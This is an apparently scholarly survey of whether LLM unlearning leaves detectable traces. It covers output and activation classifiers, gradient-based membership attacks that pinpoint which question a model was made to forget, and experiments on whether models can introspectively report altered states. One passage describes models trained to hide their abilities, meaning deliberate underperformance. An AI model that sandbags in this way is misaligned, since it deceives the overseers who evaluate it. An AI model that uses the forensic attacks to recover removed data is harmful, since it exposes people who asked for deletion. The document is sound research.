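In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell an unlearned model from its original. They asked both versions the same questions, labelled each response with the version that produced it, and trained a small neural network to predict the label. Paper Notes' summary of the study lists four models (Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B), which the researchers unlearned on WMDP with RMU or NPO. The test questions came from WMDP, MMLU and UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat requests. The MMLU and UltraChat questions represent prompts unrelated to the forget set.

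The classifiers take either the model's text answers or its pre-logit activations as input. Another language model turns each whole answer into a vector. The pre-logit activations are the last vectors the model computes before it scores the possible next tokens. Anyone who can chat with a model can collect its text, but reading these activations normally requires running the model oneself.

NPO was easy to detect. Text alone identified Zephyr's NPO version 99–100% of the time on all three sets of questions. But NPO can damage a model badly, as it did one that Gu and colleagues tested, so the classifier may mainly have detected damage. (Nobody needs a classifier for a gradient-ascent model that repeats one word.)

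RMU leaves subtler traces because its retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their old values. Wizwand's table of published results, *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, gives these accuracies (chance is 50%), which match the text results in Paper Notes.

| Model | RMU detected from the text of MMLU answers |
|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% |
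| Yi-34B | 95.8% |

The figures were lower on UltraChat, at 67.6% for Llama and 87.5% for Yi. When the classifier read activations instead of text, detection of RMU on unrelated prompts was generally above 90%, even for Zephyr, whose text was almost useless for detection. The study's headline figure of over 90% on unrelated prompts holds for activations and for NPO, but when the classifier reads only text from RMU models, it holds only for Yi's answers to MMLU questions.

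These accuracies are for single answers, but an observer can collect many. If errors were independent and equally common for both versions, a majority vote over 21 of Llama's MMLU answers would identify the version correctly more than 99% of the time.

Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. Their evidence is weak because the four models come from different families and were unlearned in separate runs. Llama's text was also slightly easier to classify than that of the larger Qwen model. A better test would compare several sizes of one model family, unlearned to the same degree.

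The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on its training data. When the researchers trained it only on Llama's answers to WMDP questions, it was right 95.5% of the time on WMDP and 51.8% on MMLU. When they trained it on an equal mix of WMDP and MMLU answers, it reached 93.2% and 78.9%. The trace on unrelated questions therefore differs from the one on hazardous topics in more than strength.

An observer also needs labelled answers from some model both before and after unlearning. Chen and colleagues report on their conference poster that activation classifiers trained on one model worked well on others, though Paper Notes reports that classifiers trained on Llama transferred poorly.

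### The shift along the leading direction

To see where the trace lies, Chen and colleagues used singular value decomposition. They put the activations into a matrix with one row per answer and subtracted the average row. The decomposition finds the direction $v_1$ along which the rows vary most, called the leading right singular vector. Each answer then gets a score

$$p_i=(x_i-\bar x)\cdot v_1$$

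where $x_i$ is its activation vector and $\bar x$ the average. If the unlearned model's scores are mostly higher or mostly lower than the original's, unlearning has moved the activations along that direction.

In Yi-34B, NPO produced such a shift in the final layer, even on unrelated questions. RMU did not, but its shift was visible in layer 13, in a part of the model whose weights it had changed. A classifier could still detect RMU from the final activations.

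An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the original model's activations on four questions are (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0), and unlearning adds 0.5 to the second number each time. If we pool both models' activations, the first number still varies most, so scores along this leading direction are the same before and after unlearning, but the second number separates the two models perfectly. If unlearning had added 10 instead, the second number would have become the leading direction, with scores of −5 for the original model and 5 for the unlearned one.

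Chen and colleagues describe the trace as spreading nonlinearly to the final layer. The evidence in Paper Notes is a two-dimensional map in which the two models' final activations form separate groups. The mapping method used the labels, which makes separate groups more likely. The example above also shows that a straight boundary in some other direction could separate the activations. Testing a linear classifier on new answers would show whether the trace is nonlinear.

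### Unlearning compared with other kinds of training

A classifier that distinguishes a model from its unlearned version may be detecting traces that any further training would leave. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. It subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of random web texts, and averaged the difference over 10,000 texts. Converting the baking model's average difference into tokens gave words such as "Culinary", even though the texts had nothing to do with baking. A language model given these readings was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models.

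None of the 33 models had been unlearned, but unlearning also trains a model on a narrow subject. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, and the retain set in unlearning may have a similar effect. A useful control would be to fine-tune Yi-34B in the ordinary way on the same biology papers. If the classifier labeled that model as unlearned too, its accuracy would be weak evidence that it detects unlearning in particular.

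There is a further gap between differing from the original model and differing from a never-trained reference. The reference has not been through unlearning, so it has no trace of it. But a classifier might still tell it from the original, because no two training runs give quite the same model. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured this variation by teaching invented facts to nine small models and retraining references without the forget set several times. From one retraining to another, the loss on a fact typically moved by less than 0.93 nats. (A nat is a unit of log probability, and a drop of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.)

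Kaleem compared unlearned models directly with a reference. The experiment included people whose birth cities the models learned, and 48 invented people whom no model was taught about. The table shows how far unlearning lowered the log probability of the correct city, relative to the reference.

| Model and method | People never taught | Forgotten people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, NPO (two runs) | −15.9 to −16.8 nats | −23.7 to −26.5 nats |
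| Qwen3-0.6B, NPO (three runs) | −10.0 to −14.6 nats | −23.2 to −46.1 nats |
| Qwen3-0.6B, RMU (one run) | −1.2 nats | −7.8 nats |

The first column measures general damage, and the rest of the drop is specific to the forgotten people. RMU did almost no general damage by this measure but still made the forgotten city about 2,400 times less likely than the reference did. These unlearned models therefore differ from models that are simply ignorant, even where linear probes found no more of the removed knowledge in them than in the reference. The test requires no access to the model beyond its output probabilities, but the tester must know the right answer and have a reference model.

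An unlearned model can also give a forgotten answer a higher probability than a model that never learned it would. Yang and Yeung studied unlearned models that matched the reference well on the wordings used in training. On new paraphrases, these models' loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, which means that they gave the facts a higher probability and had residual knowledge. This is the opposite of what happened in Kaleem's models, where unlearning had made the answers too unlikely, although Kaleem cites it as the same effect.

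If unlearning makes the true city far less likely than every other city, an observer can identify it by picking the least likely one, so the evidence that the model was altered is also residual knowledge of the correct answer.

A model may have been altered even if tests of its outputs find no trace of the change. Yang and Yeung built models that simply subtract 10 from the scores of the forgotten answers, and in 12 of 45 cases these models passed every output test in the study.

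### Finding out which question a model has unlearned

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) ask in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* whether an observer can tell which items developers made a model forget. An ordinary membership inference attack tests whether a record was in the training data, while their version, FUMA (Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks), tests whether it was in the forget set.

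An earlier version of the paper, *FUMA* by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, describes the main test. Each copy of Llama-2-7B unlearned one question-answer pair about a TOFU author or a real public figure, by gradient ascent with a retain loss. Training repeated the pair 600 times and changed only LoRA layers, small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The attacker received the unlearned model and five questions, including the unlearned one, but no answers. In the harder setting, all five questions were about the same person.

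| Attack | Success, any subject | Success, same person |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Loss on the question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Loss over several sampled answers | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| LoRA gradient ratio | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The gradient of a question's loss shows how strongly the loss would respond to small changes in the weights. The most successful attack compares its size in two parts of the model:

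$$s(q)=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{LoRA}}\,L(q)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{\text{other}}\,L(q)\rVert}$$

where L(q) is the loss for question q. The attacker picks the question with the highest ratio. With 1,000 candidate questions, this attack still succeeded 98% of the time. When the attacker had only a list of people, it first picked the three likeliest and then searched all the questions about them. Out of 2,878 possible questions, it named the right one for 90% of the 30 models tested.

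Mou and colleagues suggest that unlearning raises the loss on one question but barely changes it on neighbouring ones, and the gradient measures how steep that rise is. The loss itself is a poor guide because some questions were already harder than others. Subtracting the original model's loss on each question removes much of that variation, and doing so raised the success rate from 19.8% to 49.3%.

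The 99% result depends on being able to see the LoRA layers separately. A developer can merge them into the ordinary weights before releasing a model, which makes the ratio impossible to compute from the released model alone. Gradients outside the LoRA layers identified the target 32.7% of the time, which is above chance but far from certain. Mou and colleagues argue that the attack should also work on models unlearned without LoRA, because changing the size of the LoRA matrices made no difference. This is weak support because every model they tested had LoRA layers. Training 600 times on one fact is also unusually concentrated, although the attack's margin grew when they unlearned up to 20 facts about a subject.

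GPT-4's near-chance result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' success with text. Their classifier learned from labelled answers and had to recognise a change to the model as a whole, whereas GPT-4 had no labelled examples, and each model it was tested on had unlearned just one fact.

FUMA reveals the question but not the answer, so an attacker might learn that someone asked for a person's address to be removed without learning the address. Other attacks reveal more. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) reports that unlearned texts remained highly detectable, and that an attacker with the weights from before and after unlearning could in some cases accurately reconstruct the texts.

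### Forgotten facts and never-learned facts

*SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task at an Italian evaluation campaign for language technology. The task was to build detectors that separate forgotten facts from facts a model never learned. The organisers fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on invented actors, then applied one of five unlearning methods. Detectors had to label each actor, or each fact, as retained, forgotten or never used.

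Berta and Cerquitelli present one of these detectors in *Eraserhead at SVELA*. It computes the average, spread, extremes and entropy of the model's token scores at every step of an answer, summarises them over the whole answer, and passes the summaries to a simple classifier. Detectors were scored by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three labels and averages the results. On whole actors, this detector scored 0.32 for the smaller model and 0.33 for the larger, compared with 0.28 and 0.29 for the organisers' baseline. The best entry scored 0.36.

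These scores are close to chance. In the data, 64% of the items were retained, 16% forgotten and 20% never used. If the test items had the same proportions, random guesses in those proportions would score 0.33.

Savelli and colleagues conclude that retained facts are fairly easy to identify, whereas forgotten and never-used facts are hard to tell apart. But the detectors' F1 on retained facts was no higher than 0.78, the score from labelling everything "retained". Since the detectors could not reliably find even the retained facts, their failure to separate forgotten from never-used facts is little evidence that the two look alike inside a model.

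### From a classifier's reading to the model's own report

An unlearned model may be unable to report a trace that a classifier can detect. Chen and colleagues trained their classifiers on labelled outputs from two versions of a model, but an unlearned model has no access to its earlier version when it answers a user. FUMA's best attack uses gradients, which a model does not compute while it answers.

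The shift that RMU causes in the middle layers is different because it is present during the answer and later layers receive it, so it could in principle influence what the model says about itself. But a classifier's success does not show that those layers use the shift, and Reisizadeh and colleagues proved that some information in the final activations cannot affect the output. Even when the text carries a trace, the model may not state what the classifier infers. In an example from Paper Notes, the RMU version of Yi-34B correctly answered a question about clustering algorithms with a sensible explanation. Its activations on such questions revealed the unlearning, but the answer read like the original model's. Self-report experiments can test whether a model can put such a trace into words.

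## Whether a model can tell that its own knowledge was altered

A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that asks unlearned language models whether anyone has removed knowledge from them. In the closest experiment, Gu and colleagues asked models that had just refused to answer whether they were sure they didn't know. They conclude that RMU and similar methods rarely lead a model to recognise that it lacks the knowledge, but they did not ask the models how they came to lack it. In the related field of knowledge editing, which replaces single facts in a trained model, *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains an outside classifier to tell edited facts from original ones. The search found no study in that field in which the model itself reports the edit.

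The evidence is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from experiments in which researchers briefly disturbed a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected the change. A smaller part comes from models that researchers fine-tuned to behave in a particular way and then asked to describe themselves.

### Reading, inferring and being told

Suppose a model has unlearned Carmen Montenegro's genre and then says, correctly, that somebody removed facts about her. A trace of the unlearning in its activations might have led directly to that answer. Or the model might have failed on questions about her, answered similar questions about other authors, and inferred from the difference that the gap was unnatural. Or somebody might have told it, in the prompt or during training.

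Only the first of these would count as introspection as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) defines it. The paper sets four conditions. The model's description of its state must be accurate. The description must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. This influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also internally represent the state as its own before describing it. The paper's experiments do not test this last condition directly.

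A model that was told its knowledge had been altered fails the second condition. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its training included that statement. Similarly, a developer could add "I was trained to forget this author" to the replies used in refusal tuning. The model would give an accurate report without detecting anything, and it would give the same report if the unlearning had failed.

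Inference from failures does not meet the third condition, though some definitions of introspection are looser. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only an accurate report and a causal link between the internal state and the report. Failures on Montenegro questions stem from the altered weights, so an inference from those failures might qualify.

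Models seem to be poor at inferring from their own output that they were tampered with. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) swaps words in a model's answer while the model is still writing it. In all 19 models tested, the text after the swap became more surprising by the model's own probabilities, but almost none of them reported tampering. When a model did mention the anomaly, it blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. An unlearned model that reads its own garbled answer might also give an explanation other than tampering. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tells unlearned models that an answer was wrong or asks them "Are you sure?" to test whether the forgotten answer comes back, but it doesn't examine how the models explain their mistakes.

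One way to separate reading from inferring is to compare the model with an observer. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted itself better, so it must have used something the examples don't contain. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model may only have been simulating its own answer. An unlearned model could likewise predict that it will fail on Montenegro's genre by trying the question internally and failing to produce an answer, but so could a model that was never trained on text about her.

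### Eight open models and a change they did not report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, ran a carefully controlled test on eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each model gets an ordinary benchmark question, for instance in arithmetic or general knowledge. While the model processes it, the researcher zeroes, scales, adds noise to or replaces one part of the computation, such as the activations at one layer. The weights stay the same. The model then has to report whether anything changed, how sure it is, where the change was, what kind of thing changed, and what the change took away.

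A model that always answers "yes, something changed" would be right on every altered run. Ferrara therefore paired each altered run with a sham run, which asked the same questions but changed nothing. Other runs used a random disturbance to test whether the model noticed the particular change or only that something was disrupted. A text-only observer, an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the visible text, answered the same questions.

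The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score g than a sham run, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(g_{\text{altered}}>g_{\text{sham}})+\tfrac12\Pr(g_{\text{altered}}=g_{\text{sham}})$$

For yes-or-no answers, this score equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the rate of "yes" on altered runs and the rate on sham runs. A model that reports a change on 30% of altered runs and 20% of sham runs scores 0.55.

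Over more than 78,000 measurements, no model's answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs in a way that Ferrara considers above chance. In the largest set, with 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007. Ferrara also calculated how large an effect the data still allow, and put the limit at 0.15 percentage points above chance. The two models in that set also had the most additional tests:

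| Measure (chance is 0.5 or 50%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's yes-or-no answer, AUROC | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
| Linear probe at the altered layer, accuracy | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Copy trained to report such changes, AUROC | about 1.0 | not tested |

The alteration left a clear trace in the activations: when Ferrara trained the probes on later layers, up to the last ones before the answer, they made no errors on the 48 test examples. After training on 400 altered and 400 sham runs, the copy of Qwen correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs in a test with new directions of change. This shows that the test can register a successful report. Ferrara concludes that the information is present in the activations but is lost before the verbal report.

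That conclusion goes a little too far. The probe learned from 144 labelled examples what altered and unaltered activations look like, whereas the untrained model had only its current activations and no labels. Part of what the model lacked may have been a standard of comparison, rather than a way to report on its activations.

The limit of 0.15 points also applies to only two models. The test that covered all eight had 508 pairs, with as few as 10 for one model, and the individual scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.527. Many answers were unreadable, and more of these came from altered runs than from sham runs. In the largest set, counting them as "no change" instead of dropping them reversed the sign of the tiny effect. The two main models also gave nearly constant answers, and a constant answer scores exactly 0.5 whatever the model detects internally. Qwen almost always said that nothing had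 changed, and in the eight-model test Mistral reported a change on 95% of altered runs and 89% of sham runs.

Qwen's stated confidence averaged 0.86 when nothing had changed and 0.62 when something had, and it distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the strongest result among eight models, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it, but the interval (0.572 to 0.723) is well above chance. A disturbance might lower a model's confidence in any answer, so the drop doesn't show that Qwen detected the change itself. Several other models' raw answers also varied with disruption in general. Phi-4, for example, reported a change on 58% of runs with a random disturbance and on 30% of runs with the targeted one.

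The question closest to unlearning is whether a model can say what a change removed. Researchers can't score the model's answer when the change sets a layer's activations to zero, because this removes no named concept that they could check the answer against. Unlearning would provide a correct answer, because researchers know what was in the forget set.

### Injected concepts in Claude

Lindsey's experiments, on Anthropic's Claude models, gave a more positive result. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it to talk about a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector that represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

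At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly, on about 20% of trials. The production models never reported an injection in 100 control trials, which had none. Injection also did not make Claude say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models in the study, did best, while base models without chat training did no better on injected trials than on control trials.

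The explanation in the prompt mattered a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" 20% of the time without injection and 42% with it, but only 2 of 50 answers looked like introspection. Asking an unlearned model such a general question would probably reveal little, even if the model could detect injections as well as Opus 4.1.

Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's response. Claude usually said that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Claude apparently compared the word with earlier activations that represented what it was going to say. In an unlearned model, the altered weights produce both those activations and the answer, so the two would agree.

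### A signal that Qwen doesn't put into words

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked at probabilities instead of finished answers. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, removed the vector, and then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. By then, only stored activations from the earlier text could carry the signal.

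With a plain question, injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model's earlier activations remain available to it, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability was then 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. They also converted activations from intermediate layers directly into token probabilities. A strong "yes" appeared at around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60, and faded sharply in the last two or three layers.

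This may explain part of Ferrara's null result. Ferrara had each model give its most probable answer, so a rise in the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, or even to 39.9%, would still have produced a "no". Ferrara also mostly damaged activations, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a meaningful concept. When they replaced the concept with random noise of the same size, the probability of "yes" barely changed.

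Why the signal fades is unclear. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Macar and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B, in which removing a direction linked to refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Chat training may teach models to deny what they detect. If so, refusal tuning could make an unlearned model less likely to report an alteration, but nobody has tested this.

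The informative document did not help every model, and it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance. In Qwen, a passage of meaningless filler text raised accuracy from 68% to 84% when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient, so the improvement did not always depend on the document's content.

For unlearning, the most telling variant is one in which the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept. With the informative document, Qwen detected the injection with 84% accuracy under this description and 70% under the true one. It was in effect agreeing that someone had changed its weights when only its activations had changed. An unlearned model that answers "yes" to "Has anyone altered your weights?" could therefore be right by accident.

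### What the models detect

Several groups have studied what a model responds to when it reports an injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B responded to nothing specific. By the paper's adjusted measure, the model seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections also made it more inclined to say that humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, this shift was nearly identical to the shift toward reporting an injection.

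The same model did well on a task where a bias towards answering "yes" could not help. Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked which one. The model chose the correct sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, though only for injections in the early layers.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, repeated this with nine sentences and successive training stages of the open model OLMo 3 32B. Early in training, a linear probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model had therefore learned, without any training on the task, to report information that a probe could already read early in training. Moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 cut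 the model's accuracy to 37.7%, so Ferrara's result, which came mostly from layer 16, may not reflect a general inability. However, the vectors were four times as long as a typical activation, and a probe could find the altered sentence fairly often even in a network with random weights, so a model's ability to report such a crude change implies little about whether it could report subtler ones.

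Detecting a change is also easier than identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither reported one in the control trials, of which Qwen had 30 and Llama 50. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and when Qwen named a wrong one, it said "apple" three times out of four. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models sense that something is unusual and then guess what it is. An unlearned model with the same ability might report that something was wrong but name a random subject as the missing one.

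The control questions make even the detection seem unreliable. At one of the better settings, Qwen under injection said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so some of the signal was specific to that question.

An independent researcher tried to replicate Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B and had no successes in 400 trials. The replication used a compressed version of the model and tested two concepts at layer 84. Further attempts at layers 70, 90 and 100 also failed. This conflicts less with Lederman and Mahowald's findings than it appears to, because they got their best results at layer 30. In their tests at layer 80, the model named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent answers, which would give about three successes in 400. The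 replication is fair evidence that Lindsey's strict criterion is hard to meet outside Claude, but not that Llama detects nothing.

Singh and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an experiment with only normal and injected trials cannot separate "someone changed my activations" from "my current state is unusual", because both are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported injections on these trials too, even after instructions to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

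They add that even perfect accuracy would not show how the model detects injections. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds some length could detect them reliably without the model monitoring itself. Confusing a strange state with a strange input would be a serious weakness in an unlearned model, because unfamiliar names and badly worded questions also produce strange states.

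### From temporary changes to lasting ones

All these experiments temporarily changed the activations, usually on part of the text, and left the weights unchanged. The rest of the text served as a baseline. In Hahami and colleagues' test, nine sentences were normal and one was not. Suppose some component of the activations is about 1 on ordinary sentences, and an injection adds 5 to it on the fourth sentence. The values are then 1, 1, 1, 6, 1 and so on, and a later layer can find the odd one out by comparing them. If training permanently adds 5 on every sentence, all the values are 6 and none stands out. To notice the change, the model would need some record that the value used to be 1.

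Unlearning usually affects some subjects much more than others. If RMU were used to remove knowledge of virology, a prompt about both virology and cookery would produce altered activations on the virology text and nearly unaltered ones on the cookery text. But activations on the two subjects also differed before unlearning, and the model cannot tell how much of the difference comes from unlearning without its old activations for comparison.

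RMU may still be the most promising case, because the shift it causes resembles an injected vector and reaches later layers that were not trained on it. But Lindsey's results suggest that any reaction would be weak. Random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors before Claude detected anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. If an unlearning method trains all the layers, the later ones can adapt to the shift, which would remove even this sign of the change.

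Another possible cue is the unusually low probability that Kaleem's unlearned models gave to the correct city. Someone who knows nothing about a person's birthplace would still favour large cities over small ones. If a model rates Paris far below much smaller towns as one person's birthplace, that rating conflicts with its general knowledge of cities. Detecting the conflict would require no memory of the model's earlier state, but whether a model could use it to report an alteration is an open question.

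Some direct evidence about lasting changes comes from models that learned a new behaviour. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that fine-tuned models could describe their new behaviour even when they were trained with a rank-one LoRA adapter, the simplest kind. Adding a single vector to the activations reproduced nearly all of the effect. For changes this simple, it may not matter much whether the weights or the activations are altered.

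In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much less self-knowledge across a wider range of behaviours. They fine-tuned hundreds of models to behave in particular ways, such as always choosing the cheapest home or introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. When simply asked, Qwen3 models of three sizes described their implanted behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the larger models did no better.

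The researchers then trained one small set of extra weights, the introspection adapter, across many of these models, each paired with its correct description. When attached to models not used in its training, the adapter raised the rate to 37.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used a similar adapter to make models summarise knowledge gained in fine-tuning.

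The adapter may provide the baseline for comparison that a model lacks by itself, because it learns how variants of one base model differ from that model. When the base model already had the behaviour during the adapter's training, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22% to 8% for one of the two behaviours tested and from 26% to 10% for the other. This fits the idea that the adapter mainly reports differences from the base model it was trained with, although it must do more than that, since the rates stayed above zero.

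None of the models that Shenoy and colleagues list had undergone unlearning. The closest are two that other researchers trained to hide their abilities. Ten detection methods had failed to identify these two reliably. With the adapter attached, they described something like deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for models that had other hidden behaviours. Their answers never identified exactly what they were hiding. Both models also still had the hidden abilities, so this is evidence about withheld knowledge rather than removed knowledge.

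An acquired behaviour is easier for a model to report than a missing fact. A model that always picks the cheapest home can describe this tendency by, in effect, checking which home it would pick. If a model has lost Montenegro's genre, all it can check is that it doesn't know the genre, which is also true of every model that was never trained on text about her.

### An experiment that could decide

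A direct test requires models that lack the same facts for different reasons. TOFU's invented authors suit this. The sham-trained model in the table never learned about Montenegro, one of those authors, but goes through the same unlearning procedure as the model that did.

| Model | Learned the facts about her | Went through unlearning | Correct answer to "Did you lose facts about her?" |
|---|---|---|---|
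| Original | yes | no | no |
| Unlearned | yes | yes | yes |
| Sham-trained | no | yes | no |
| Never-trained | no | no | no |

The unlearned and sham-trained models should be equally damaged. This needs checking because Ferrara's work shows that disturbances of equal size can disrupt a model's output to very different degrees. Researchers could adjust the sham training until both models' answers on unrelated subjects had changed by the same amount.

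The models should have at least several billion parameters. Kaleem's models are convenient to train but probably too small to answer questions usefully, since the smallest model in Ferrara's study gave a usable answer on only about one trial in seven. Researchers would also need many copies of each kind of model, with different authors chosen at random for each copy, because a model can sometimes guess the answer from the question. For example, a model asked whether it has lost knowledge of bioweapons might answer yes because developers often unlearn that subject. If Montenegro is unlearned in some copies and never taught in others, a model can't tell from her name which was done to it.

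Each copy should first get the questions in a fresh conversation, before it has answered anything about the authors. A copy that does better than chance there cannot be relying on failures in its earlier answers. Each copy would then answer questions about several authors and say again whether it had lost anything, which tests whether it can infer the loss from its answers. Finally, the researchers would tell each copy that it had undergone unlearning, which would be true for half the copies and false for the other half. If the false statement produced as many detailed accounts of lost knowledge as the true one, the accounts would be worthless as evidence.

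Disturbing a model easily shifts it towards answering "yes", so a yes-or-no question is not enough. A better question lists ten authors the model cannot describe, one unlearned and nine never taught, and asks which one it used to know. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and a general bias towards "yes" would not improve the score. This test would also fill the gap in Ferrara's study, because there is a record of what was removed. The other nine authors should go through the same sham training in that copy of the model, so that it cannot answer correctly just by picking the author the procedure touched. Researchers should record the probability of every option as well as the final choice, since Qwen's signal appeared only in the probabilities.

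The text-only observer would read each transcript and answer the same questions as the unlearned model. An untouched copy of the model can serve as the observer, but a classifier trained on labelled transcripts from other copies is a stronger one. Chen and colleagues have shown how much such a classifier can find in a model's ordinary answers. If the unlearned model does no better than the observer, an outsider could infer everything in its report from the text.

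Suppose that 40% of the unlearned copies report that they have lost facts, compared with 38% of the sham-trained copies, 10% of the never-trained ones and 5% of the originals. The unlearned copies' reports would then reflect the procedure or its damage rather than the loss of facts. If the rate for the sham-trained copies were 12% instead, the unlearned copies' reports would have to depend on something left over from before unlearning, so by the strict standard the facts would not have been fully removed.

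The number of copies limits what such a test can detect. Ferrara could collect thousands of pairs from one model because each change lasted only one run, but an altered set of weights counts as one case no matter how many questions researchers ask it. With 30 copies, half of them unlearned and half sham-trained, about 20 would need to answer correctly to beat guessing at the usual 5% level.

If the models fail, two checks would show whether the failure is informative. Researchers could train an introspection adapter on some of the copies and test it on the rest, to see whether any report is possible. They could also include Kaleem's deliberately suppressed models, which certainly still hold the knowledge. If the adapter worked on those models but failed on the ones unlearned with standard methods, those methods would have left less for a model to report. If it failed on both, the test might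 be too weak.
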